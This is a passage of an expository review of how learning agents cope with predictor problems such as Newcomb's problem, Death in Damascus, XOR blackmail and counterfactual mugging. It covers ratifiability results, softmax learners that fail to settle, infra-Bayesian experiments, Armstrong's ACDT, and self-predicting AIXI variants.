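Always taking one box is the best policy, but it is not ratifiable, because taking both is worth 5 more at every p. The only ratifiable policy is always taking both. A program that starts at p = ½ therefore learns that taking both boxes is worth more and does it more often, and its average payoff falls from 7.5 towards 5. The program compares the two acts accurately at each p, but it never measures how changing p affects the payoffs of both.

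The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts the act itself with 99% accuracy, including the outcome of any random choice, the problem is an ordinary environment in which one-boxing pays far more. The same kind of program then learns to take one box.

A program that stops exploring can also keep a good policy that is not ratifiable. In that case the theorem requires only that the actions the program continues to take have equal values. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so a program could go on taking one box because it no longer tries the alternative. Even this does not always help. In another of their examples, the two actions have expected rewards

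- first action: 1 − 100(p − ½)²
- second action: −100(p − ½)²,

where p is the probability of the first. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. Since the first action is always worth 1 more, a program that keeps exploring can settle only on p = 1, which earns −24.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and transitions change continuously with the action probabilities. (Appel and Kosoy's condition concerns changes in the distant future.) But a program may be unable to reach such a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be, and the agent gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A common kind of program takes the action that currently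 looks best, except for a small probability ε of trying another. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it never settles on the ratifiable policy. It may visit both cities equally often over time, but Death responds to its current probabilities, so with ε = 0.01 it earns only about 0.2 on average.

Another common kind, called softmax, favors actions that look better but keeps some randomness, which a "temperature" controls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p and Damascus is worth 10p. These are equal at p = 2/3, which is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The temperature after n rounds was n to the power −α, so a higher α meant faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, with 20,000 runs for most values of α and 510,000 for closely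 spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. The program reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate showed a clear kink at α = 0.5.

Even with slow cooling, a program may never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Close to that policy, learning pushes the program further away. They prove that if a softmax program uses the same learning rate for every action and keeps exploring as it cools, its policy almost surely never settles.

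They suspect, but have not proved, the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent picks each move with the same probabilities as the agent. They ran each kind of program five times, and the runs did not appear to settle. The programs that usually took the best-looking action switched between moves in longer and longer cycles. The game also shows that a ratifiable policy can do badly. An agent that always plays rock always draws, and no policy has a better average. But always playing rock is not ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the three moves evenly, which earns −3 on average, the worst result of any policy.

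Despite these failures, a program could still learn from experience in such problems by estimating the payoff as a function of its whole policy. Bell and colleagues suggest that this would avoid the difficulty in principle, but they leave open how practical it is. Even a small problem has an enormous number of policies, so the program would have to generalise from the few it has tried.

### An agent that already knows the predictor

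The infra-Bayesian program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* does compare policies. In its Newcomb experiment the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the open box holds 1. The program considers a range of probabilities p of taking one box, and passes its chosen policy to the predictor. A predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

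p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

Always taking one box earns 10α on average. Always taking both earns 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. The two are equal when

10α = 11 − 10α, so α = 0.55.

The experiment varied α from 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing, to 1. In averages over 1,000 episodes, the program took both boxes when α was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, as it should. At exactly 0.55, every value of p gives the same expected reward.

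The experimenters had given the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn from its rewards, as the paper acknowledges. With both known, each policy leads to a single probability distribution. The worst-case rule therefore made no difference, and the program chose as an ordinary updateless agent would. The experiment usefully confirms that the code can represent a policy-dependent environment, but it is no evidence that an agent could discover one.

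The paper does include a test of learning, though without a predictor. One of two levers gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in risky worlds the better lever also sometimes carries a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program learned the reward rates but planned for the worst case on whether its world was safe or risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, against 65% for a Bayesian program that wrongly expected 99% to be safe. Planning for the worst case led to more regret when 99% really were safe, with a median of 39.6 against 0.4 for a Bayesian program with the correct prior.

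### Learning which arrows to draw

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way for a causal decision theorist to learn that the world depends on its policy. In causal decision theory (CDT), the graph of the problem has arrows from the decision only to its ordinary effects. An agent using Armstrong's (a)causal decision theory (ACDT) also considers graphs with extra arrows from the decision to any other part of the problem, including past events. It learns from experience which graph predicts best, then uses that graph to choose as CDT would. ACDT does not specify what the extra arrows mean physically.

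In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent repeatedly names 0 or 1 and gets 3 if its number differs from a predictor's forecast, but −1 if they match. A CDT agent treats the forecast as independent of its choice, so it expects to earn at least ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on average by naming the number it thinks is less likely to be forecast. If the predictor is nearly perfect, the agent loses almost every round and still sees no reason to stop. An ACDT agent notices that the forecast follows its choice, adds an arrow to its causal graph, and leaves the game. In Newcomb's problem, it can learn to take one box after trying both acts a few times.

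The XOR blackmail is a harder test. Among the rounds in which a letter arrives, paying always goes with a house free of termites, so an agent that studies only those rounds will draw an arrow from paying to termites. To correct this, it has to compare longer periods under each policy. Letters come 99% of the time when its policy is to pay and 1% of the time when its policy is to refuse, but termites occur 1% of the time under either policy. The right graph therefore has an arrow from the policy to the letter but none to the termites, and an agent that finds it will refuse to pay. A CDT agent refuses from the start. Armstrong thinks an ACDT agent can eventually reach the same conclusion, but may need more evidence.

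ACDT in its basic form does not pay the counterfactual mugger. The agent decides only on heads, but the $10,000 arrives on tails, when there is no decision to draw an arrow from. Armstrong suggests drawing the arrows from the agent's policy or code instead. This would also help with Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. At any fixed p, the closed box is full equally often whichever act the agent takes, so only an arrow from the policy can represent how the box's contents depend on the agent.

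An agent would still be unable to observe some of the ways the world depends on its policy. In Armstrong's example, the money in a Newcomb problem goes to a charity that may not exist, and the agent never finds out whether anyone received it. Its experience gives no direct evidence of whether the payout depends on its policy, so it would have to generalise from predictors whose responses it has seen. Watching other agents face the same predictor could also help, but the agent would first have to learn that they resemble it.

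### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work gives an agent a single model of both its observations and its own actions, and lets it learn any connection between them. This work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, with more weight for simpler ones, and picks the actions with the best expected payoff. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. This works for repeated Newcomb problems in which the predictor foresees the act, since an ordinary environment can represent them, but AIXI's environments leave out any dependence on the policy itself.

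*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses Joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that applies the same kind of prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations. Each hypothesis therefore predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. When the agent considers an act, the hypotheses that predicted it gain weight, so the agent reasons as in evidential decision theory (EDT).

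This can interfere with learning even in a very simple world. Suppose the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that Joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. Under AIXI's model, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. The failure is connected to the way the universal prior reserves some probability for the sequence ending, so its predictions for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is open. No program could compute the sequence of actions that causes the failure, and they do not know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce it.

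Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) obtain stronger results in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes an entire universe, including the agent's own behaviour. If the true universe has positive weight in the prior, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet when several such agents interact. Adding a missing agent to another agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its behaviour, so the second agent may no longer be among the first agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by proving that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

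Their prior also gives an agent a reason to expect dependence before it has seen any. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the shared part of their programs has to be described only once. The prior favours shorter descriptions, so it favours universes in which the agent's behaviour is evidence about how others will behave. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that recognises its copy in this way predicts that both will make the same choice, and cooperates.

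Over time, these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) states that this equilibrium does not require an agent's model to be accurate about actions that have probability zero. The paper proves that if agents of a related, trainable kind settle at a point where they perfectly predict everything that happens, they are in such an equilibrium. Two exact copies that always defect could also be in one, if each believes that its own cooperation would not stop its twin from defecting. Both would predict every round correctly and never see evidence against that belief.

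A self-predicting agent also handles observations as EDT does, so it refuses to pay in the one-off counterfactual mugging and pays in the XOR blackmail, even if it understands both problems perfectly.
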